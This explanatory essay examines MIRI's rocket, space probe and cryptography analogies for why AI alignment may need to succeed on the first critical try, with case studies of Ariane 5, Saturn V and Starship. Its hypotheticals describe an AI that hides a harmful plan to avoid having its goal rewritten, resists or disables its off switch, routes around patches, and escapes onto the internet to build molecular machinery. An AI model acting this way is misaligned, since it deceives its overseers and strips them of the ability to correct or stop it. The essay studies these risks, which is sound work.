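# Rocket, space probe and cryptography analogies for getting AI alignment right the first time

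## The claim that alignment must work the first time

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Programmers face small versions of this problem every day, when a program follows its code literally but doesn't do what they meant. They run the program, see what goes wrong, fix it and run it again. In the 2010s, several writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded research group in Berkeley, California, argued that this method would fail where people needed it most.

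The MIRI writers were concerned about superintelligence, an AI that exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work. They thought such a system could easily end up with goals slightly different from those its developers intended, and that it could act on those goals in ways nobody could reverse. They also thought a fast takeoff was likely, meaning that AI would go from roughly human-level to far superhuman too quickly for people to respond along the way. On this view, the developers of the first dangerous system get no second attempt. To convey the difficulty, the writers compared alignment with building rockets, building space probes and cryptography, the design of codes that must withstand attempts to break them. They used these comparisons to argue that researchers should work out the basic theory of alignment before anyone builds powerful AI.

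### Two talks and three comparisons

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) said to treat alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe" in *AI Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. Nate Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, modelled *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk to Google staff, on that lecture. He called for the care that engineers would give "a security-critical rocket-launched space probe".

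In the rocket comparison, the stress of launch breaks parts that would hold in an aeroplane, and running an algorithm at a smarter-than-human level may likewise break things that worked in a weaker system. In the space probe comparison, engineers can correct a fault after launch only if the equipment that receives corrections still works. In the cryptography comparison, which Yudkowsky hedged with a "sort of", a powerful AI searches a vast number of possible actions and, like a code-breaker, may find paths its designers never considered.

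These ideas had been in MIRI's writing for some years. In his notes to the lecture *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky credited Luke Muehlhauser with the link to computer security. In MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that people proposing safe AI designs kept asking how a design would work when they should have been asking how it would fail. His example was an AI that only answers questions, choosing the answer it predicts will bring about the stated goal. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might tell the patient that death is certain and soon, so that the patient commits suicide and the disease is eliminated at no cost.

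Soares first developed the rocket comparison at length at the end of 2015, in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, and thanked Yudkowsky for the idea. He imagined a civilisation that learned to fly before it had calculus. Its engineers might reach space by trial and error but would still not know how to steer for the Moon. He argued that before attempting that, they should be able to say how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth. He thought AI researchers could not yet answer their own version of this question. Yudkowsky expanded the comparison into a fictional dialogue in 2018.

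### Why a faulty system might resist repair

Both speakers explained the problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom runs a program with a utility function, a rule that scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program estimates the expected score of each available action and takes the action with the highest. This leads to a flood for two reasons. The function leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, so flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score. It also sets no point at which to stop, because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance, and one more bucket may raise the chance that much.

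Pulling the plug doesn't obviously help either. A broom that Mickey has switched off can't fill cauldrons, so if its program models its surroundings well enough to find actions that prevent the shutdown, those actions will score higher than ones that permit it. Soares insisted that this involves no rebellion or hunger for power, only a program following its code. Nearly any goal would give the same result. Yudkowsky's example was two travellers, one going to Toronto and one to Tokyo, who both start by taking a car to the airport. Systems with quite different goals would likewise all do better by gaining resources and staying switched on. MIRI writers call this instrumental convergence. They pair it with goal orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have practically any goal, so greater intelligence alone will not align its goals with what its makers wanted.

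Most modern AI systems learn from data instead of having their goals written out by hand. Soares thought that this did not remove the difficulty, and he offered evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains only by how well they passed on genes, yet people came to value love, beauty and good food for their own sakes, and invented birth control. He expected training to leave a similar gap, with a learned goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it when the system gains new options. Evolution is a single case, and no engineer oversaw it, so it shows that such a gap can arise but not how often to expect one.

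### The "first critical try"

The best-known wording of the claim that there is no second attempt comes from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general abilities at or above the human level. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system, because "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He put "first critical try" in quotation marks, so the phrase may have been in circulation already. The Stanford lecture had expressed the idea six years earlier, in the remark that "You may have only one shot".

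The critical try, in this sense, is the first time people run an AI capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe in conditions that would let it do so. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that can design self-building molecular machinery and has its developers' permission to build it, a system without permission that gets onto the internet and pays an unwitting person to mix the ingredients, and a system that can manipulate people through any two-way channel it has. Because most of his examples need no permission, the critical try could happen during what the developers regard as a test, rather than at a planned launch.

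The standard he set for success was lower than the phrase suggests. He would have accepted a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counted alignment as solved if there were any survivors. He did not require proofs or a system that shares human values in every detail. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. The difficulty, in his account, is that scientists ordinarily need many failures to learn what such a textbook would contain, and in this case one of those failures would kill them.

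In the same essay he added a deadline. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to do so, so a cautious developer cannot simply wait. He held that either constraint alone, one try with unlimited time or unlimited tries before a deadline, would be a severe challenge by historical standards. The two claims need separate evidence, because the deadline depends on a forecast about competition between developers and the single try depends on what one failed system could do.

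### How much depends on a fast takeoff

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of his Stanford lecture, Yudkowsky distinguished three premises about AI capability. Absolute capability is the premise that AI can reach the human level, and so become able to recognise, for instance, that its programmers will change its goals if they dislike its behaviour. Capability advantage is the premise that AI can go beyond humans and gain a technological lead. Rapid gain is the premise that it can do so quickly. Yudkowsky said that most people found rapid gain the most controversial of the three, and that it was "not necessarily the part that most of the disasters rely upon". Readers nonetheless often take fast takeoff to be the foundation of the whole argument.

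His account of the disasters mostly supports this. The central one, which he called a context disaster, requires only that the AI's options widen. While an AI is weak, the best available way of meeting its goal is harmless, and its developers collect excellent evidence that it behaves well. Later it grows more capable, a harmful option that scores better comes within reach, and the earlier evidence no longer applies. In his example of an AI built to produce smiles, this happens several times before any sudden jump. He compared the mistake to drawing balls from one barrel and trusting the statistics when drawing from another. The AI's new options may differ just as much from the old ones if they take ten years to appear.

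The speed of AI progress determines how much warning people get. Yudkowsky said that without rapid gains in capability, a long chain of earlier developments would let researchers learn that danger was near, and they could begin alignment work then. Soares gave rapid gain more prominence, making it the third of his four main propositions. He argued that a company might buy a promising start-up and give its system much more computing power, that a system might improve suddenly on gaining access to the internet, and that an AI able to improve its own design might set off a feedback loop. His example is less dramatic than the word "takeoff" suggests, with problems that had looked a decade away becoming problems to solve within the next year.

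Even in a slow takeoff, there must be some first occasion on which a system could do irreversible harm, so there is still a first critical try. But a slow takeoff shrinks the step between that occasion and the last safe one. If the step is small enough, the developers may already have seen and fixed nearly everything that could go wrong.

### Be careful, start early, do theory first

In two sentences at the end of his talk, Soares called for rigour and caution, for doing "the legwork as early as possible", and for formalising basic concepts so that others could criticise them. Yudkowsky similarly closed by telling his audience to take the problem seriously, not to put off thinking about it, and to state their ideas definitely enough for others to find the mistakes. Both men treated this as one attitude, but it contains three conclusions, each of which assumes more than the one before.

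The case for caution requires the fewest assumptions. It requires only that very capable AI is possible, that good goals do not arise by default, and that some failures could not be repaired. Someone who thinks engineers will learn nearly everything they need from weaker systems can accept all three and still want the last step taken slowly.

The case for starting early also assumes that the work takes a long time that later effort cannot shorten, and that work done now will apply to systems whose design nobody yet knows. To support the first assumption, Yudkowsky pointed to textbooks in which a slightly modified equation carries a citation ten years later than the original, a sign that the small modification took ten years. The second is harder to defend. Under the LessWrong posting of *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), one commenter compared MIRI's work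 to tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V Moon rocket based on what they knew about fire arrows. Another commenter, defending the essay, replied that MIRI's work was closer to Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, a hard task but a much easier one than making a Saturn V safe centuries ahead of time.

The reply is good, but its defense of starting early assumes that the early work should be theory. There were other reasons to start early. Soares argued that some lines of AI research might lead to systems much easier to align than others, which would make early work useful for choosing between them. MIRI also had a precedent from computer security, where researchers successfully studied covert channels, hidden ways of passing information out of a system, decades before anyone saw one in the wild. The same post conceded that nobody knew whether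 early work on AGI would be useful in that way.

Putting theory first requires three further assumptions. The missing ingredient must be understanding rather than engineering experience, people must be able to gain that understanding without having the systems in front of them, and it must apply to whatever AI developers build. Yudkowsky supported the first assumption with a test. If you could not write the program even with unlimited computing power, he argued, you are confused about the problem itself, and faster machines will not help. His example was chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power would play perfectly, and 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

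Alignment failed the test even on small problems, and the off switch is the clearest instance. The aim is a system that pursues its normal goal until someone presses a button and then shuts down, with no incentive either to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. One proposal gives the system its normal utility function while the button is off, and while it is on gives it a shutdown utility function plus a correction term:

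θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Each maximum is the best expected score the system could get under that function. The correction makes the two states equally attractive, so the system gains nothing by steering towards either. But it also cancels any loss from disabling the button. The system therefore behaves as though the probability of a press were zero, and will delete the button as dead code or build helpers that ignore it. Soares, who worked on the problem, said in 2017 that the state of the art had not moved much further. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists other puzzles of this kind as MIRI's research agenda, including how to reason about mathematical claims that the reasoner has not had time to prove, and how a system could come to trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

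The off-switch result is evidence that something basic was missing, but weaker evidence that theory would supply it in time or in a usable form. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion published by the funder Open Philanthropy, one participant guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", quite unlike what one would build with safety in mind from the start. If so, a theory of clean, well-specified agents might not apply well to the first AGI systems. Soares answered that alignment theory was abstract enough to apply to many possible designs. He also admitted that a civilisation without calculus might put its effort into studying the aether, and that nobody can be sure in advance which research will be fruitless. He did not want all building to stop until the theory was perfect, since Moon missions do not need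 a unified physics.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the lecture that a field can also make progress by running its code, but said this might not be possible for a while with self-modifying, intelligent agents. That part of his case for theory depended on when he made it. A developer that already has capable systems can take a different approach. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes catching and correcting misaligned systems even if nobody has solved alignment. Someone can firmly believe that alignment must work on the first critical try and still agree with Anthropic about how to prepare for it.

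### Three kinds of iteration

The phrase "getting it right the first time" does not distinguish between three ways engineers learn from failure. Before using a system, they can test it, or a weaker version of it, in a setting where failure is tolerable. They can repair it after launch or release. If it is lost, they can build another.

The MIRI writers denied only the last of these outright, for the case where losing the first system means everyone dies. On testing before use, Soares said that developers could do all the test runs they wanted, and Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would yield a great deal of information. But they doubted that the lessons would carry over. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that to expose the dangerous problems early, researchers would have to foresee every one of them, produce them on purpose in systems too weak to do harm, and find solutions that still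 held in strong systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), noted that people do sometimes get complex things right on the first try, including the Moon landing, by first working in low-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. The disagreement about AI is over whether the low-stakes settings would be similar enough.

Soares thought an AI could be repaired while in use, but only if the parts of the system that accept corrections work properly from the first real deployment. He did not take this for granted, because of the off-switch problem. An AI with the wrong goal may be able to prevent a correction, whereas a probe with a dead antenna is only unable to receive one.

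Engineers in a field that allows no repeat attempts may therefore still have succeeded through years of testing, or through repairs made from the ground, so the field can be mistaken for a first-try field. To judge a comparison, one has to find out how much of each kind of iteration the engineers had, which features of the field made it possible, and whether an AI system has the same features.

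## Rockets and failure under stress

Rockets and aeroplanes depend on much the same physics, yet a far larger share of rockets explode than of aeroplanes crash. The MIRI writers attributed this to the greater stress on rockets, and expected a similar gap between weak AI systems and strong ones. In the lecture transcript on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky's example of a weak system was a robot that someone is trying to make "stagger across the room".

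He described search as putting stress on an AI, as heat, pressure and vibration do on a rocket. A more capable system compares more possible actions and predicts their results further ahead, so it has more chances to find one that scores well for a reason its developers overlooked. He likened this to a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold and starts to behave in ways its programmer did not intend.

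### An AI built to produce smiles

Yudkowsky used a story to explain the problem, though he did not claim it was the most likely outcome. Programmers build an AGI whose utility function counts smiles. During development, it can produce smiles only by making the people around it happy, so it does that, and everyone is pleased.

The programmers then improve the code and add hardware. The system has no new arms or motors, but it can now predict the effects of subtler plans. One plan that scores well is to inject people with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the system goes back to cheering people up.

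After the next upgrade, the search finds a plan that the penalty doesn't cover, which is to alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of natural opiates. By now the system also has a crude model of its programmers. It predicts that if they saw the first steps of this plan, they would rewrite its utility function, which would lead to fewer smiles, so the highest-scoring plan is to keep looking helpful. The programmers may even be excited, because the AI seems to be getting new moral problems right.

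The last jump comes when the system can improve its own code faster than the programmers can, or when Google buys the company and adds 100,000 processors. The system works out how to design proteins and uses them to build its own molecular machinery. After that, people can stop it only if someone has already solved the off-switch problem.

Yudkowsky called the step from heroin to natural opiates a "nearest unblocked strategy". When programmers forbid one plan, the search moves to the closest plan the ban doesn't cover. He thought a system made of a utility function and five patches would certainly blow up when it got smarter, even though each patch would seem to work when it was added.

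Foresight is of limited help because the highest-scoring outcome usually lies at an extreme that people don't think to check. If the goal is smiles, that outcome might be galaxies tiled with molecule-sized smiley faces. Yudkowsky's real example was the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed that an AI should seek to compress data about its environment, since both science and art do this. Yudkowsky pointed out to him that a machine could score far better by encrypting long streams of ones and zeros and then revealing the key, which would let data that had looked random compress to almost nothing.

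### Drawing from a different barrel

Numbers make Yudkowsky's comparison with two barrels of balls easier to judge. Suppose someone draws at random from a barrel of good and bad balls, putting each ball back. If a fraction p of the balls are bad, the chance of drawing n good balls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 10,000 good draws in a row, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 balls in 10,000 are bad, because a higher share would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

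The person then draws a green ball from a second barrel. The calculation was correct, but only for the first barrel. Making an AI smarter is like switching barrels, so Yudkowsky held that statistics gathered while a system was weaker than its makers cannot guarantee anything about it once it is smarter than humans.

This is statistically sound, but it doesn't establish how different the second barrel is. Engineers change barrels whenever they build a faster aircraft or a taller bridge, and they cope by working out what has changed or by testing under the new conditions. Neither method works in the smiles story. The programmers don't know which options an upgrade will open up, and from the second upgrade on, the system's behaviour in tests, unlike a rocket engine's, depends on what it predicts the testers will do.

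### Why small defects might matter more

Soares argued that rockets fail more often than aeroplanes partly because they pass through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, and do so faster. They are also full of explosives, so a small fault is more likely to destroy the vehicle. He thought minor inaccuracies in an AI system could likewise lead to serious harm, including deception, once the system could model that the actions of people around it affect its success, that those people act on their beliefs about the world, and that its own actions can change those beliefs.

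The most persuasive part of his case is in a footnote about two kinds of mistake. A system with false beliefs will do badly by its own measure, which gives it a reason to correct them, and the false beliefs limit how much it can get done. A system that has learned a slightly wrong goal will see nothing to correct and will use all its competence to pursue that goal. Greater capability therefore tends to reduce false beliefs while making errors in the goal more dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on the rocket analogy, and nothing in a rocket corresponds to it.

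Yudkowsky has also used rockets to argue that surprises will mostly be unwelcome. People building their first rocket will be wrong about something, he said, but it would be astonishing if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. That seems right for a finished design but less convincing for a forecast of how hard a project will be, because some of the problems a forecaster lists never arise.

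### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 launcher, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented case of software that worked until conditions changed. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the software's handling of a single number.

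Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and motion. Their design was almost unchanged from the previous launcher, Ariane 4. Part of their software aligned the units before lift-off, which takes 45 minutes or more. On the earlier rockets, engineers let this part run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the board presumed that engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

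While it ran, the alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could never get that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded that limit.

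The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind, on the assumption that errors came from random hardware faults and that the other unit would take over. But the other unit ran the same code. The backup failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, sending out a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data. The rocket's main computer treated the pattern as a real change of direction and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct it. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters separated, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket, as designed.

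The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an overflow, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they judged that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That judgment was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

This is very close to Yudkowsky's second barrel. The software had worked on many Ariane 4 flights, and the engineers treated that as evidence that it would work on Ariane 5's different path. The duplicate unit didn't help because it had the same defect. The board concluded that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct, whereas the Ariane programme had assumed the reverse.

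The board also found that an ordinary ground test would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated signals matching Ariane 5's predicted flight, but nobody did because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The partners had also planned to include the real units in full flight simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software in a simulation with the actual flight data and reproduced the whole failure.

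The case therefore supports the claim about stress, but it also shows that testing can do more than the MIRI writers allowed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky assumed that researchers would have to foresee each dangerous problem to expose it early. A complete simulation would have exposed the faulty number conversion even if nobody suspected it, because the engineers knew the path that Ariane 5 would fly. To run the equivalent test on an AI, developers would need to know what situations a more capable system will face and what options it will find in them. According to the barrel argument, they lack this knowledge. Ariane 5 flew again in 1997 and launched the James Webb Space Telescope in 2021.

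### How engineers made the Saturn V reliable

The Saturn V, which carried Apollo astronauts to the Moon, had five F-1 engines in its first stage, each much more powerful than any engine the United States had flown before. At that size, the burning fuel could set off pressure waves in the combustion chamber. The burning then amplified the waves, which could grow strong enough to wreck the engine in a fraction of a second. In 1962, such waves destroyed an engine on a test stand.

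Engineers could not solve this problem, called combustion instability, by calculation. Teams at NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, changed the design of the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber, and then fired the engine at full scale. While it ran, they set off a small explosive charge inside the chamber to start the waves. If the waves died away quickly, the change had helped. The teams repeated this over several years until they had an injector that reliably damped the waves. They used theory to choose which changes to try and the firings to find out which ones worked. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a LessWrong post, argues that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but that many of the other problems were at least as difficult. Combustion instability is a good example of such a problem.

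The Saturn V also came closer than most rockets to succeeding on the first attempt. Engineers had usually flown a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then added live ones on later flights. In 1963, George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, decided that the first Saturn V would fly with every stage live, an approach called all-up testing. That flight, Apollo 4, succeeded in November 1967. Astronauts rode the rocket on its third flight, Apollo 8, in December 1968.

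All-up testing cut the number of test flights but relied on extensive ground testing, in which engineers had already fired every stage. The first flight succeeded, but the rocket still had serious faults. On the second flight, in April 1968, it shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart. Nobody was aboard. Engineers diagnosed and corrected the faults before Apollo 8.

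In the F-1 tests, engineers deliberately provoked a dangerous failure while it was still harmless, which Yudkowsky doubted AI researchers could do. But the tests worked because the engineers could run the real engine at full power on a stand, instead of trusting a small engine to behave like a large one. For an AI capable of irreversible harm, a full-power test might itself be the first critical try.

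### Starship's losses

SpaceX has relied far more on flying and losing vehicles to develop its Starship rocket. Between 2019 and 2021, it flew upper-stage prototypes on eleven short tests. The full rocket, an upper stage on a booster, first flew on 20 April 2023 and exploded over the Gulf of Mexico a few minutes after launch. In *Why the explosion of Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket*, the space policy scholar Wendy Whitman Cobb (2023) called it a "very successful failure". Both stages exploded on the second flight in November, which lasted about eight minutes, twice as long as the first. Fortune (2023) quoted the SpaceX commentator Kate Tice as saying "We got so much data".

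By early December 2026, Starship had flown 15 times. The usual count of ten successes and five failures covers only the launch, and several rockets that launched well were lost on the way down. The table lists the flights on which SpaceX lost a stage before the stage finished its planned flight or made a controlled landing.

| Version of Starship | Flights | Upper stage lost | Booster lost |
|---|---|---|---|
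| First (2023–2024) | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second (2025) | 7 to 11 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| Third (2026) | 12 to 15 | none | 12, 13 |

That makes six upper stages and six boosters. Flight 15, in November 2026, is harder to classify. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, after 14 orbits. The booster ran low on fuel, diverted to the Gulf and completed a landing burn before its flight termination system fired. Other accounts call this a controlled splashdown. The table also leaves out losses on the ground, such as an upper stage that blew up in a test in June 2025 (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*).

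The upper-stage losses fit the claim about stress fairly well. SpaceX had the first version working by Flight 4, then introduced an upgraded upper stage on Flight 7 and lost three in a row. Success with boosters didn't carry over smoothly either. The tower caught three boosters from the first two versions, but the only attempt so far to catch one from the third version was on Flight 15. The third version did not repeat the upper-stage losses. According to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026), the third version's first upper stage reached the Indian Ocean under control despite engine trouble, then toppled over and burst into flames as SpaceX had expected.

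SpaceX has responded to each round of failures mainly by changing the rocket and flying again. TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) gave 16 December as the earliest date for the next flight, though SpaceX had not confirmed it. Rocketry is therefore good evidence that new conditions expose hidden faults, but not of what happens when engineers get only one try, since rocket engineers have rarely had that constraint.

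### Whether a lost rocket is a fair comparison

After the first Starship exploded, Yudkowsky tweeted that someone whose most powerful rocket didn't reach orbit and land safely the first time might be a great rocket executive but wasn't qualified to run an AGI company. He added, "Neither is any other human". In *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) described how badly the tweet was received. Jeffrey Ladish, who shared much of Yudkowsky's concern, replied that Musk's plans had never depended on a perfect first flight, because a rocket company can learn from an explosion. The investor Paul Graham said the two cases involved totally different trade-offs in risk.

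Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky's point was sound but the tweet had failed to communicate it. Yudkowsky meant that a species able to build a safe superintelligence on its first try, in a hurry, would also find much easier things easy, so its first Starship would have landed. He was using the explosion to show that humans are not that species, not to criticise SpaceX for testing.

The explosion is weak evidence because SpaceX wasn't trying very hard to avoid it. In the comments on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, one reader argued that it showed only that a Starship programme with no failures would have cost at least 1% more, or perhaps 10%. He wrote that if getting AI right the first time added 10% to its cost, that would be manageable, but doubling the cost would be a problem and multiplying it by ten would be a hard political problem for society. Another reader thought reliability was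 much more expensive, and that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the budget and time. The first reader doubted this and asked for examples. Neither had data, and the Starship record doesn't show who is right, since SpaceX has never tried to build the rocket without losing any.

In the same exchange, the first reader agreed that nobody could launch a new rocket successfully at the first attempt, at any reasonable cost, without experimenting beforehand. But he said that having no second chance after a failure is different from having no chance to experiment, and he thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on confusing the two. The Saturn V supports his distinction. Losing the crew of Apollo 8 would have been unacceptable, but NASA was able to prepare with years of test firings and two flights without a crew.

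Mowshowitz answered that experiments on weak systems can show that an alignment technique doesn't work, but can't show that it will keep working in a system powerful enough to take control. He wrote that the first-try problem depends on four claims: that some AGI will be the first one capable of wiping people out, that aligning it differs in important ways from aligning earlier systems, that the attempt either works or doesn't, and that failure is final. If any of these is false, he wrote, the problem becomes much easier. Rockets bear mainly on the second claim, and the evidence from them is mixed. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in a way that destroyed it, but engineers could have discovered the difference on the ground. One reader suggested testing an AGI inside an isolated virtual world, and another replied that people had already proposed this and were arguing over whether such a simulation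 could be realistic and secure enough.

Mowshowitz also drew a lesson about haste from the first Starship launch. The rocket badly damaged its launch site, and regulators grounded Starship while they investigated. By his account, SpaceX had flown without the proper launch pad because nobody wanted to wait for it, although the company was hardly in a race with anyone. He expected AI developers to face far more pressure to launch before they were ready.

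## Reaching the Moon without Newton's laws

Yudkowsky also used a rocket analogy that isn't about explosions. His fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, published in October 2018, is set in a world much like the one in Soares's 2015 essay, where engineers can build rockets but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion and gravity. According to a comment beneath the dialogue, Soares's essay began as an attempt to rework an early draft of it.

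### Alfonso and Beth

Alfonso, a sceptic, questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. He has heard that malevolent spirits from the celestial realms might possess "spaceplanes" and turn them on their makers. Beth's worry is more mundane: if you point a rocket's nose at the Moon and launch it, it may end up somewhere else, whether you are Google, the US government or North Korea.

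Alfonso's replies are sensible by the standards of his world. He suggests that Beth's institute test fin designs with aeroplane engineers, or that a pilot adjust the course on the way. He asks whether she can prove that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss. She can't, because her colleagues don't know how to do realistic calculations. They study simplified cases instead, such as the cannonball question from Soares's essay, which she calls the "tiling positions" problem because the ball has to keep returning to the point where it started.

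This strikes Alfonso as absurd, since everyone knows that Jules Verne's idea of firing people into space from a cannon doesn't work. Beth agrees that it doesn't work, but she chose cannons because people have studied them mathematically since the sixteenth century, so her colleagues can say exactly how an ideal shot will hit the ground. But they can't even prove that a rocket with realistically varying thrust won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square.

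Most of these details match something in MIRI's work or in the way people reacted to it.

| In the dialogue | In AI |
|---|---|
| Spirits that possess spaceplanes | News stories about machines turning evil |
| Fins that keep a plane steady in wind | Safety work on present-day systems |
| Cannons | Formal logic, the basis of much early AI research |
| Firing a cannonball so that it circles the Earth ("tiling positions") | Designing an agent that builds successors with its own goals ("tiling agents") |
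| Adding up many tiny vectors ("logical undiscreteness") | Assigning probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted ("logical uncertainty") |
| A soft landing on the Moon | A superintelligence that does what its developers intend |

Readers who know some physics will recognise the tiny vectors as integral calculus and the circling cannonball as an orbit. Beth doesn't have those concepts yet, so she has to defend research whose value she can't demonstrate.

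### Newton's cannonball

Isaac Newton used the same picture. He imagined a cannon on a mountain so high that air doesn't slow the ball. As the gunner adds powder, each ball lands farther away than the last. Because the ground curves, a fast enough ball never lands.

School physics gives the speed. Gravity near the surface accelerates a falling object by g = 9.81 metres per second every second, so the ball drops g/2, or about 4.9 metres, in its first second. In that second, a ball moving sideways at v metres per second covers v metres. Over that distance, the surface of an Earth of radius R curves away below a level line by about v²/2R. If the two drops are equal, the ball ends the second as high above the ground as it began:

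v²/2R = g/2, so v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

After that second, the ball is in the same situation at a different place, so the next second goes the same way. It circles the Earth in about 84 minutes and then repeats its path.

A ball needs more energy to escape the Earth's gravity for good, gR joules per kilogram if it starts from the surface. A ball moving at speed v has ½v² joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Setting these equal gives the escape speed, v = √(2gR), or about 11.2 kilometres per second.

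The same law applies to the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the cannon is. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so in one second the Moon should fall towards the Earth by 4.9 metres divided by 3,600, or 1.4 millimetres, and it does. Beth's toy problem therefore leads to a description of the Moon's motion. She suspected it might be that important, but admitted that she couldn't know in advance.

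### Why pointing at the Moon doesn't work

Suppose the gunner fires straight at the Moon at exactly escape speed. Gravity slows the ball all the way, and it takes about 49 hours to cover the 384,000 kilometres. By then the Moon has moved about 180,000 kilometres along its orbit, more than fifty times its own width. The Earth's rotation gives the ball some sideways speed in the same direction, but far too little to catch up.

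The gunner could aim ahead of the Moon, but how far ahead depends very sensitively on the ball's speed. A ball that leaves 10 metres per second too fast, an error of less than 0.1%, arrives about an hour and a half early. The Moon moves by more than its own width in that time, so a gunner who guessed would need to be extremely lucky to hit it.

Alfonso's pilot wouldn't necessarily help either. In June 1965, the astronaut James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini 4 up to the spent upper stage of his own rocket by pointing at it and firing his thrusters. Speeding up lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, where it takes longer to go round, so thrusting toward an object ahead tends to leave the pursuer further behind. McDivitt gave up to save fuel. Specialists already understood the effect, and six months later Gemini 6A used it to come within about 30 centimetres of Gemini 7. The episode supports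 Beth's view that theory is needed, but NASA was also able to recover from the failure and learn from it.

Crude rules can sometimes replace a theory. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that a spacecraft in Earth orbit can reach the Moon by thrusting towards it as it rises over the horizon. This is roughly right for a slow trip of about five days. The spacecraft swings halfway round the Earth on a long ellipse, rather than flying straight at the Moon, and the Moon, having moved about 65 degrees, arrives at the far end at about the same time. Engineers in Beth's world might have stumbled on this rule, but only after learning how to reach orbit and how long to run the engine.

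### Agents that build their successors

Beth's cannonballs stand for AI systems that rewrite their own code or build other AI systems. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) defined the subject as the theory of self-modifying agents whose successors are very similar to them, like repeating tiles on a floor.

He used Gandhi to introduce the problem in the lecture transcript published by MIRI. Gandhi doesn't want people murdered, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him a murderer. An AI that understood its own code should likewise avoid changes that would replace its goal. The question is whether anyone can write a program that provably behaves this way while still improving itself.

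A noughts and crosses program can easily check a new version of itself before switching to it, by playing through every possible game to confirm that the new version never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky regarded this as cheating, because it works only if the old version can predict everything the new one might do. A program that could predict every move of a chess champion would already play as well as the champion.

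However, people can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur even though they can't predict its moves. MIRI wanted an AI to be able to reason about its successors in this way, and called the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

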